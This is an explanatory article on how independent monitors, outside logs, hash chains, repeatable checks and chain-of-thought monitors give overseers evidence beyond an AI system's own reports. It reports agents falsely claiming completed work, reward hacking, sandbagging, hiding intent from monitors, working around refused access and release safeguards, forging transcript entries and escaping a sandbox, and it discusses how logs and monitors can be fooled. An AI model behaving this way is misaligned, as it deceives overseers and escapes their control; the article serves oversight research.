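# Independent monitors of AI systems: how human overseers get information the system did not supply

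## What an independent monitor is, and why a system's own account is not enough

An independent monitor of an AI system is a separate program, model or group of people that gathers or judges evidence about the system and reports to the person responsible for it. That person then doesn't have to rely on the system's own description of its work. Engineers have long used software to monitor machines and industrial processes, and banks use it to look for fraud in card payments. *Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) applies this approach to AI. People set expectations for an AI system's output, and a monitoring system compares the output with those expectations and flags whatever falls short.

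The need for independent monitors has grown with agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, editing files and running programs. Users rarely follow each step. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the agent's final report then often becomes the main account of what it changed and what it established.

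The evaluated system is the AI system under examination. The overseer is the person who must decide whether to accept, question or stop what it does. A self-report is anything the evaluated system produces about its own work, including its answer, a stated confidence, an explanation or a final summary.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a fault in a payment service, and the agent reports "all tests pass". (Tests are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones.) The programmer, who is the overseer here, can accept the repair based on that message, or she can use a monitor. Monitoring runs in a loop. A program gathers evidence, for example by copying the delivered code to a clean machine and running tests that the agent could not edit. A rule, a model or a colleague then judges the result. The programmer receives the verdict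 and accepts the repair, asks a question or sends the work back, and the loop starts again with the next version. If any step fails, the others are no use, so even thorough tests give no protection if nobody reads the results.

The agent's message can also be true and still mislead. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, includes a coding example that its designers induced rather than found in ordinary use. Three tests ran and all passed, but the agent had changed no files. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that the implementation was incomplete and that the visible tests left out a whole class of inputs. It then reported that all tests passed and the task was ready for release. A monitor that reran the three tests would have confirmed the message, while one that compared the files before and after would have found that nothing had changed. Similar cases occur without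 any inducement. In one real session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done", although the delivery the user wanted had not taken place.

### Evidence, judgement and interests

A monitor can be independent of the system it evaluates in three ways. It has separate evidence when its facts come from somewhere other than that system. It has separate judgement when its mistakes fall on different cases from the system's. It has separate interests when neither the monitor nor whoever runs it gains from a favourable verdict. A monitor can have one of these without the others, as some possible monitors of the coding agent show.

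| Monitor | Separate evidence | Separate judgement | Separate interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has a second copy of the agent's model run fresh tests and interpret the results | yes | no | yes |
| The customer shows the agent's message, and nothing else, to another company's model | no | partly | yes |
| The agent's developer has its own engineers test the repair before a sale | yes | yes | no |
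| The agent's developer asks the agent to look over its own message | no | no | no |

A monitor model from a different company is only partly independent, because models from different companies can share mistakes. Onnes recognised early that a monitor that learned good behaviour from the same kind of data as the AI system would end up much like that system, and she proposed rules written by people instead. Separate evidence must also be something the evaluated system cannot alter. A log file that the system can rewrite is closer to a self-report than to a measurement. The company that chooses which tests to run and whether to publish the results has interests of its own, even though a test script has none.

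### Why self-reports mislead

Independent monitors are needed partly because a system that gets a task wrong often judges that it got it right. The gap in knowledge that caused the error can also hide it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 demanding repairs to real software. They showed each finished repair to a second instance of the model that had made it and asked how likely the repair was to be correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, against an actual success rate of 35%. It was 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the second instance had not done the repair, these estimates measure how well a model can assess work of its own kind.

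The models' estimates barely distinguished correct repairs from faulty ones. Given one of each at random, the models rated the correct one higher in about 51 to 58% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. An overseer therefore couldn't identify the good repairs just by discounting the inflated averages.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers one reason a system's own account is not enough. Its agents used code to operate business software, which returned an error for a malformed instruction but nothing for a poor business decision. The agents therefore got almost no feedback on whether they had done the right thing, and they almost always reported success. Self-reports still carry some information. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), which used 1,140 short programming tasks, every model overestimated its success rate in advance, but most did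 better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they could not.

In ordinary use, the problem is common but not universal. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports by coding agents against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and the researchers do not offer the figure as a rate for all agents. They also examined a separate set of 339 claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had conceded the point, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. The edits, checks and uploads were often real but did not support everything the agents claimed, and the agents did not usually invent work outright.

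In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents using twelve recent models read the files they were asked to review. They checked the transcript, which records a run's messages, reasoning and tool calls, and counted a file as read if the transcript contained even one line found in no other file. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final response or failed to mention the gap.

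Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted to gaps missed even more, 77%, but their reports warned the reader. The benchmark has only five scenarios, which its designers made large and intricate because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour, so the rates apply to demanding review work, not to agents in general.

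Better models may not cure this. Smyth and colleagues found that, once a review was incomplete, the more capable members of a model family were about as likely to mislead as the weaker ones. OpenAI's reasons for shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggest the same. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what actions it had taken. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at completing tasks. Both accounts draw on a Wall Street Journal report and on remarks by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and neither gives the size of the decline in accuracy. Still, a model that finishes more of its work but describes it less accurately is some evidence against expecting honest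 reporting to improve with competence.

Training gives another reason to doubt a system's own account. Developers improve models by rewarding outputs that a judge, either a person or another model, approves. The judge can reward only what looks right to it, so a convincing wrong output gets the same reward as a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experimental evidence of this problem. People had three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. After the model was trained this way, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming, while correctness barely changed. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

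In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with rewards based on the votes of a weaker Gemini model that served as a fixed judge. The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy, not for training. Accuracy peaked early and then fell while reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Adding a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong held off most of the decline, as long as the researchers capped the length of its critiques. Because the judge was a model and the subject was mathematics, the experiment is evidence that training for approval can reduce accuracy, but little evidence of how fast this would happen with human judges.

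It is less certain whether this mechanism explains the false reports of working agents. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. But false reports could also arise without a fooled grader. If the work was always easy during training, the model always finished the work it claimed to have finished, so nothing in the training taught it to distinguish claiming completion from completing the work. The benchmark results don't show which explanation is correct.

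Agents' behaviour on hard tasks is at least consistent with the first. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gained access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises that report. METR found that on hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task "or appear to do so". It also said it knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

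Testing a system thoroughly before use may not show how it will behave afterwards, because a system can behave differently when it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, through simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, and that the institute thought awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour. Such awareness could have raised or lowered that figure, since a model might attack more freely if it believes the targets are not real, or behave better if it believes it is being tested.

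There is firmer evidence that agents can behave differently when they expect inspection. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's inquiry into a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts tried out ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of forged tool calls. Monitoring real work removes the need to guess whether behavior in tests will carry over, but the agent must not be able to tamper with the monitor's evidence.

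### How much a separate signal adds

Two error rates describe how well a monitor separates good work from bad. The miss rate is the share of faulty cases that the monitor passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of the work. It missed 13% of the unfaithful claims and flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. Given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model missed 40% of them and wrongly flagged about 4% of the faithful ones. The people who labelled the claims used the same records as the detector. The researchers acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors, so the real miss rate could be higher.

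Bayes' rule turns such rates into a statement about the case at hand. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a run is faulty divided by the probability that it is sound:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | faulty) ÷ P(evidence | sound)

P(evidence | faulty) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the run is faulty. The likelihood ratio compares this with the probability of seeing the same evidence if the run is not faulty, by dividing one by the other. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it doesn't change the odds that the run is faulty.

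Suppose that 10% of the coding agent's runs are faulty, so the starting odds of a fault are 1 to 9. The agent reports "pass" in 95% of sound runs and in 90% of faulty ones. The likelihood ratio of a "pass" is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, which lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9.5%, so the programmer learns almost nothing from the report. Training that rewards convincing reports pushes the 90% up towards 95%, and if the two rates become equal, the report carries no information.

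Now add an independent re-run that flags 80% of faulty runs and 2% of sound ones, so that its miss rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate 2%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.02 = 40. After "pass" and a flag:

odds = (1 ÷ 9) × (0.90 ÷ 0.95) × (0.80 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 4.2, a probability of about 81%

If the re-run raises no flag, its ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.98 and the chance of a fault drops to about 2%. The separate signal thus replaces the programmer's 9.5% estimate with a much higher or much lower one, and each suggests something to do. The result depends on how common faults are. If only 1% of runs had faults, "pass" and a flag would mean a fault about 28% of the time, and most alerts would be false.

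Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two signals are independent given the truth. Among faulty runs, the re-run must raise a flag equally often whether or not the agent reported "pass", and the same must hold among sound runs. If the re-run tends to miss the same faults as the agent, the ratio for a flag after "pass" is below 40, and 81% is too high.

The same arithmetic shows the limit of a monitor that reads only the self-report. Its verdict depends only on that report, so for any given report, the verdict is equally likely whether the run was faulty or sound. The verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds of a fault once the report has been read.

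Such a monitor can still be useful, because people misread messages. A programmer who assumes that only one faulty run in ten would produce a "pass" will put the chance of a fault at about 1%. A monitor that knows the agent's record can correct her estimate to 9.5%. It cannot move the estimate to 81% or 2%, because nothing in the message distinguishes those cases. In one session from Yang and colleagues, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line that recorded only that the run had finished, then reported "All clean". A monitor that saw only that report could not have discovered the filtering.

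### What a monitor costs

Monitoring takes money and time. When Kaddour and colleagues told their reviewing models to look for bugs instead of simply judging whether a repair was correct, the estimates became less inflated, but the number of steps nearly doubled and the price of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. That is little compared with a programmer's hourly pay, but an overseer pays it on every run, sound or faulty, and the work is delayed during the review. False alarms also take time to investigate. Leaving reports unchecked takes up time later. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, resolving a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and between five and six minutes of recorded agent time, and some cases were much worse.

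The harm from false assurance is harder to estimate. METR found that AI companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes OpenAI as writing that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

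A mediocre monitor can leave an overseer worse off than no monitor if it replaces a more effective check. In 1,000 runs of the coding agent, 90 are faulty and come with a "pass". If the programmer reads the code herself and catches half of the faults, 45 get through. If she relies on a monitor instead and it catches 80%, only 18 get through. But if it catches 40%, 54 get through, and the monitor has now approved them too.

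## Evidence from outside the system: activity records, tests and measured outcomes

The programmer's re-run was informative because the agent had no part in producing its result. Overseers can get similar evidence from computers around the agent that record what it does, from a person or program that repeats a check on the finished work, and sometimes from an instrument that measures what happened afterwards. Which of these they need depends on the question. Running the tests again shows whether the delivered code works, but finding out whom the agent emailed requires a record of the emails made when they were sent.

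### What an activity record contains, and who writes it

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, reads that text, carries out the requested actions and returns the results to the model. A full activity record of the coding agent would list every message to and from the model, every tool call, every program started, every file changed and every connection to another computer. It would also give each action's details, because an entry reading "sent an email" cannot show that the email went to the wrong person. Many records also include the model's written reasoning, which is a self-report.

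The harness usually writes the record as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Neither that model nor a second one from another company found any. Three frameworks each kept a log that nobody was supposed to rewrite, but only the framework itself wrote to it.

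A record like this can mislead without containing anything false. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason or one other in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Of the 365 records in the study that the researchers had not altered, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. Nothing in those 33 distinguished them from the other records.

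Reading records more carefully helps only a little in detecting alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one entry in each of 115 records, then asked three models whether these records and clean ones had been altered. One model caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. Another caught 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the clean ones. By majority vote, human readers caught 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

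### What a hash chain proves

Even a correct record is useless if someone can quietly change it later. The danger is real, since agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face forged tool calls in their own transcripts. A common protection is the hash chain, in which each entry stores a digest of the one before. A digest is a short number that a hash function computes from a text, and changing even one character of the text gives a completely different digest. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, the rule is:

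digest of entry n = SHA-256(digest of entry n−1, n, content of entry n)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. Here is a chain of three entries for the coding agent, with invented digests cut to four characters. The exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, and 0 means success.

| Entry | Content | Digest of the entry before | Own digest |
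|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, agent edits the payment file | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:05, tests run, exit code 1 | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | 10:06, agent reports "all tests pass" | b40a | 29d8 |

If someone later changes the exit code in entry 2 to 0, the digest of entry 2 becomes, say, 51f3, which no longer matches the b40a stored in entry 3. A forger who controls the whole log can also recompute entry 3, which makes the chain consistent again but changes its final digest from 29d8. Only an auditor who already has 29d8 can detect this. Removing entries from the end also leaves a valid chain. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators save the latest digest in outside storage that nobody can overwrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that readers of a log kept by the operator still have to trust the operator.

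The chain shows only that the entries have not changed since someone outside took a copy of the digest. If the harness had written "exit code 0" at 10:05 for a test that failed, or had left the test out, every digest would still match. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain and made it falsify its own record as it ran. It dropped the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

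### Adding a second writer

A second log, which the harness did not write, exposed those 28 records. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so Dai and colleagues placed loggers at both points. A program then compared the outside log with the harness's own record. Events missing from the record were omissions, and entries in the record with no match in the log were inventions or changes.

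The researchers then tried the method on 84 new runs, using a model from a third company and comparison rules they had fixed before the runs began. The method found 64 of the 66 planted alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, and found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. The runs lasted at most seven minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on agents that run for days.

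The location of an outside log affects what it can reveal. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failing test's output to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The log of model traffic then contained the same falsehood as the harness's record. The log on the computer contained the test's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide and gave no false alarms in 14 control runs. However, an exit code shows only that a program failed, not what it printed.

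All this assumes that the operator of the outside log is honest. Dai and colleagues partly checked that assumption against the model provider's own copies of the messages, and all 708 matched the log exactly. But the provider sees only what passes through the model, which excludes the exit codes, so its records could not show whether the operator had altered those.

A log kept by a second system also changes which claims an overseer can check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. Besides the agent's own log, the mail gateway keeps a delivery log and a separate server keeps a log of approvals. For one email, all three logs agree. Another has a confirmation click in the agent's own interface but no approval on the server, and if the server's log is complete, that email alone refutes the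 firm's claim. A third email was sent during an hour for which the server's log was lost, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it.

If an email gateway lists four emails with attachments and the agent's log lists only three, the log may be incomplete even if its signatures and chain verify. A person using the same account could also have sent the fourth email. Operators who advertise "complete, tamper-proof logs" have usually shown only that the recorded entries are unaltered. One well-documented exception is enough to refute a claim that every email had approval, but supporting that claim requires a record that would have caught any exception.

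### Keeping records and choosing which to read

In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the outside log had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and the version the researchers stored was 2.78 times the size of those records. Storing that much costs little for a few coding agents. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, consider a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities and pull their credit histories. They argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical at that scale, but they don't estimate the cost.

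They recommend logging in less detail, and monitoring most heavily where the stakes are highest, so that an agent checking loan applications is monitored more closely than one summarising meetings. A check that needs little computation can also be used to select cases for a more thorough one. Anthropic did this with classifiers that screen its models' output for policy violations, and the extra computation fell from 23% to about 1%. The thorough check is never run on cases the first one misses, so a monitor of this kind should also review some unflagged runs at random.

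Random sampling alone is a poor way to find rare faults, such as a single agent run that pays the wrong account. An overseer could read one run in a thousand, much as network engineers sometimes log one data packet in a thousand. If a fault affects 100 runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. The chance reaches 95% only when about 3,000 runs are affected. Sampling is still a reasonable way to estimate how often agents overstate their work.

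Sometimes no single company has the whole record. The bank's agent may run on one company's model and use another's identity service, and Srikumar and Nguyen note that these companies don't share their data. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes agents that work across several organisations and delegate tasks to other agents. A common format would make the organisations' records easier to combine, but they could still refuse to share them.

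Storing the bank's log for a long time puts privacy at risk, since it would be full of identity documents and credit histories. *aiAuthZ* partly addresses this by erasing the encrypted contents of an entry after a set period. It keeps their digest and the decision taken, so the chain can still be verified. An auditor can then confirm that the decision took place, but can no longer examine the material behind it.

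European Union law will soon govern some of these choices. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, now in force, has moved the date to 2 December 2027. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists automatic logging among the postponed duties. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

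Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, or who must write them. A log written only by the harness might therefore comply. The technical standards could be stricter, but the international and European standards on logging were both unfinished in September 2026.

### Checks that anyone can repeat

A record of an agent's actions doesn't show whether the result is good, but an overseer can often test that by repeating a check on the work itself. For example, a programmer can re-run the code's tests, but needs a machine with the same software versions and data. Tests that depend on the time of day or on a remote service may pass once and fail the next time, even if the code hasn't changed.

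Quotations are similarly easy to check, because a program can search the cited source for the quoted words. Dai and colleagues did this with the passages that their three reading models quoted as evidence, and found that 4%, 7% and 15% of the citations, depending on the model, quoted text that was not in the material. This search catches invented quotations, but a judge still has to decide whether a real passage supports the claim.

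Mathematical proofs allow the strictest check. A small program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, regardless of who or what produced it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means, because the program will also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

Tests have the same weakness, but worse, because they cover only what their author thought of, as in the *DecepEval* example. Correct work can also fail a test, for instance when the test requires wording that the task never mentioned. If the agent wrote the tests, passing them is close to a self-report.

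Some tests measure the wrong thing. Zhao reports on CatchBench, a benchmark he helped build for methods that detect agents with more permissions than their tasks need. Scores run from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower them. A set of five security rules scored 0.654 overall, but flagging every agent scored 0.601. On one of the six data sources, a rule that looked only at the order of items in the file scored 1.000 because of how the data had been put together, not because it could detect excess permissions. Trying such trivial rules first is an easy way to check whether a test can be trusted.

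### Measured outcomes and software doping

A fixed test is weaker still when the maker of the system knows it in advance. For more than ten years, car manufacturers sold diesel cars with illegal software that weakened exhaust cleaning outside the official test. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) explain that this was easy because each model in the European Union had to follow a single published 1,180-second speed profile on rollers in a laboratory. Programmers could write software that recognised the profile and turned off the cleaning the rest of the time.

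The affected cars passed their laboratory emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and measuring the exhaust on the road. The laboratory readings had been accurate, but regulators could learn almost nothing from them about emissions in ordinary driving. European approval of new car models now includes tests on public roads.

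Software doping is the name for hidden functions that work against the user's interest. To detect it, one needs a definition of software that is clean. Biewer and colleagues use one that starts from a standard input, here the official speed profile, and the output it produces. A contract between maker and user then sets two limits: κᵢ, how far a new input may stray from the standard one, and κₒ, how far the output may then change. For software that always gives the same output for the same input, the condition at each moment k is:

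if d(standard input, new input) ≤ κᵢ at every moment up to k, then d(standard output, new output) ≤ κₒ at moment k

Here d measures distance, such as the difference in speed or in emissions. The condition means that a car that is clean on the official profile must stay reasonably clean on any similar drive. Software that breaks the condition counts as doped under that contract.

Biewer and colleagues applied this to an Audi A6 approved in 2020. They let the speed differ from the official profile by up to 15 km/h and the nitrogen-oxide emissions by up to 88 mg/km. A search program made random changes to the profile and kept mainly those that brought the car closer to breaking the condition. The predicted emissions were 86 mg/km on the official profile and 182 mg/km on the worst one the search found, a difference of 96 mg/km, which exceeded the limit. For the 2021 model, with a limit of 40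 mg/km, predicted emissions rose only from 9 to 11 mg/km.

These figures are predictions from a few recorded trips, and the researchers left test drives of the new profiles to later work. A broken condition also doesn't prove intent, because the result depends on the limits the researchers chose. The recordings came through the cars' own diagnosis ports. A manufacturer willing to cheat in the laboratory could falsify those readings too, so they are weaker evidence than measurements from a separate instrument in the exhaust.

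The same researchers turned the idea into a monitor for people who oversee AI systems that score other people. There is no standard applicant to compare with, so the monitor takes each real applicant and searches for an invented one who is similar but gets a very different score. A function f sets how large a difference in scores is acceptable for a given difference between applicants:

fairness score = f(distance between applicants) − distance between their scores

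A negative fairness score means the system treats two similar people too differently. In one of the researchers' toy examples, a hiring system rates people from 0 to 1 using five marks. An applicant with a skill mark of 0.20 gets a rating of 0.67, while an invented applicant who differs only in a skill mark of 0.13 gets 0.49. The distance between the two applicants is 0.0313. At that distance, f allows a rating gap of about 0.126. The actual gap is 0.18, so the fairness score is about −0.054 and the monitor raises a flag.

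The overseer sees the flag together with the invented applicant, and decides what it means. In another invented case, a university's system gives an applicant, Alexa, a score low enough for rejection. It gives a much higher score to a counterpart who is identical except that his own university ranks one place lower than hers. The overseer investigates and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which suggests racial discrimination. The monitor could not have drawn that conclusion, but it saved the overseer from searching for such cases by hand among 4,096 applicants.

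A negative score always means the system breached the chosen limits, but a positive score may mean only that the search ran out of time before finding a breach. Choosing the limits is an open problem, and Biewer and colleagues don't claim that the monitor is ready for use. The monitor also has to query the system it is checking, so a dishonest maker might train that system to recognise a burst of near-identical applicants, as the cars recognised the speed profile.

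The monitor is still useful for tasks where the other methods fail because nobody ever learns the right answer. A university can't find out how a rejected applicant would have done, and often no later measurement would settle whether a legal opinion or a business plan was sound. In these cases an overseer can check whether the system's answers are consistent. This is a much weaker test than checking whether they are correct, because a system that gave every applicant the same score would pass it.

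## Reading the system's written reasoning

Records, tests and measurements show what a system did, but often not why. If the coding agent's repair fails on a rare kind of payment, the agent may have made an honest mistake, or it may have noticed the problem and kept quiet. The code would look the same either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder case, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. An overseer who sees only the model's actions can't tell conclusively whether it lacked the ability or held back.

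The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, sometimes clarifies what a log of its actions leaves unclear. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity work, Astra often asked for permission before acting, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. Its actions alone would be consistent with a simple misunderstanding, but in some of those cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised the reply as automated.

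### How a second model reads it

Developers have models write out their reasoning mainly because this improves the answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a second use for the text, called chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another language model reads it and flags what it finds. The monitor is often an ordinary model with written instructions. It receives the task and the reasoning, and usually also the agent's tool calls and their results.

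The monitor may be instructed to check for something narrow, such as whether the agent tampered with the tests, or something broad, such as whether it did anything its user would object to. OpenAI's monitor sorts suspicious conduct by coding agents into 11 categories and rates its severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. In one simulated case at this level, a user wanted an urgent release of unreviewed code, and Astra rewrote the script meant to block such releases. Level 4 covers conduct that is part of a wider plan of misconduct.

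Inside OpenAI, the monitoring system also gives each problem a priority. It pages the security team about the highest-priority problems, and people review the rest less urgently. For customers, a similar monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation when it detects something potentially serious. In some products the user then reads an explanation and decides whether the agent may continue. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because the agent doesn't wait for approval before each action.

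### Why the evidence is only partly separate

The chain of thought is a self-report, so an overseer who reads "the tests passed" in it still needs to check the exit code. But a model usually writes its reasoning to get the task done rather than to convince the monitor. In the *DecepEval* example, the agent acknowledged the unfinished work only in its reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore change an overseer's estimate of how likely a fault is, even after the overseer has read the final message.

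OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) provided early evidence of how much a model's written reasoning can add to monitoring. The researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model during its training. The stronger model had to complete partly written software so that all its tests passed, and it sometimes cheated to make them pass. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning that it could skip every test by adding a short function to the test settings, and then did so.

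The researchers compared a monitor that saw only the model's edits and commands with one that also saw its reasoning. The monitor that saw the reasoning was far more effective, and it missed almost nothing that the other caught. OpenAI's chart includes only cheating that at least one monitor caught, so it doesn't show how much both missed. The advantage of reading the reasoning may grow as the work gets longer. A planted bug is hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code, but easy to find if the model wrote down its plan to plant it.

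The same study found that when a model was penalised during training for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to apply strong training pressure of this kind to the written reasoning. The reasoning is useful as evidence partly because nobody has rewarded the model for making it look good.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

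By March 2026, OpenAI was using this method on the coding agents its staff use. These agents can access some company systems and read the code of their own safeguards. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and received the whole conversation, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes after the session ended, gave suspicious ones a category and a severity, and alerted staff. People read only the sessions that appeared problematic, which protected their colleagues' privacy.

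Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. It raised moderate-severity alerts for about 1,000 conversations, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. That is roughly seven a day, few enough for people to investigate. In one case, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI's instructions had encouraged this, and rewording the instructions made such cases rarer but did not eliminate them.

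No real conversation reached the highest severity. This could mean that nothing that serious happened or that the monitor missed it. Tarre reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work. The monitor did flag every session that employees had reported separately, but employees can only report what they notice, so those sessions were probably among the easier ones to catch.

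OpenAI supplied the agents, the monitor and the published figures. It wants to know if an agent is damaging its systems, but it also sells agents and benefits from publishing a low count of serious incidents. The monitor's judgement may also not be fully independent of the models it checks, since OpenAI built both.

OpenAI expanded the system after the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of checks, which now run while the model is still working. Small classifiers first scan a model's internal activity for warning patterns, and reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to involve a person. In September 2026, a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged it within 15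 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through the expanded system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran this test, so a new attack would be harder to catch.

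### Faithfulness and monitorability

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor can succeed even when the written reasoning doesn't show how the model reached its answer, and can fail even when it does. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the internal computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a given monitor can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline can. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability depends on the monitor as well as on the model and its text.

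Their first experiment used 200 tasks in which a model decided whether a piece of code contained a security weakness. To test whether the written reasoning was connected to the model's computation, the researchers found a pattern in its internal states associated with identifying a weakness, and neutralised it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised random patterns. This is modest evidence that the pattern affected the answer, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning was faithful throughout.

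The researchers then used a jury of three OpenAI models to judge the analyses. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the main model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury chose the right label 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models tested, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses.

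In one case, the model claimed that zero bytes inside a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury unanimously accepted the claim, but it was wrong because every function involved stops reading at the first zero byte. A human expert who had the same material as the jury rejected the claim.

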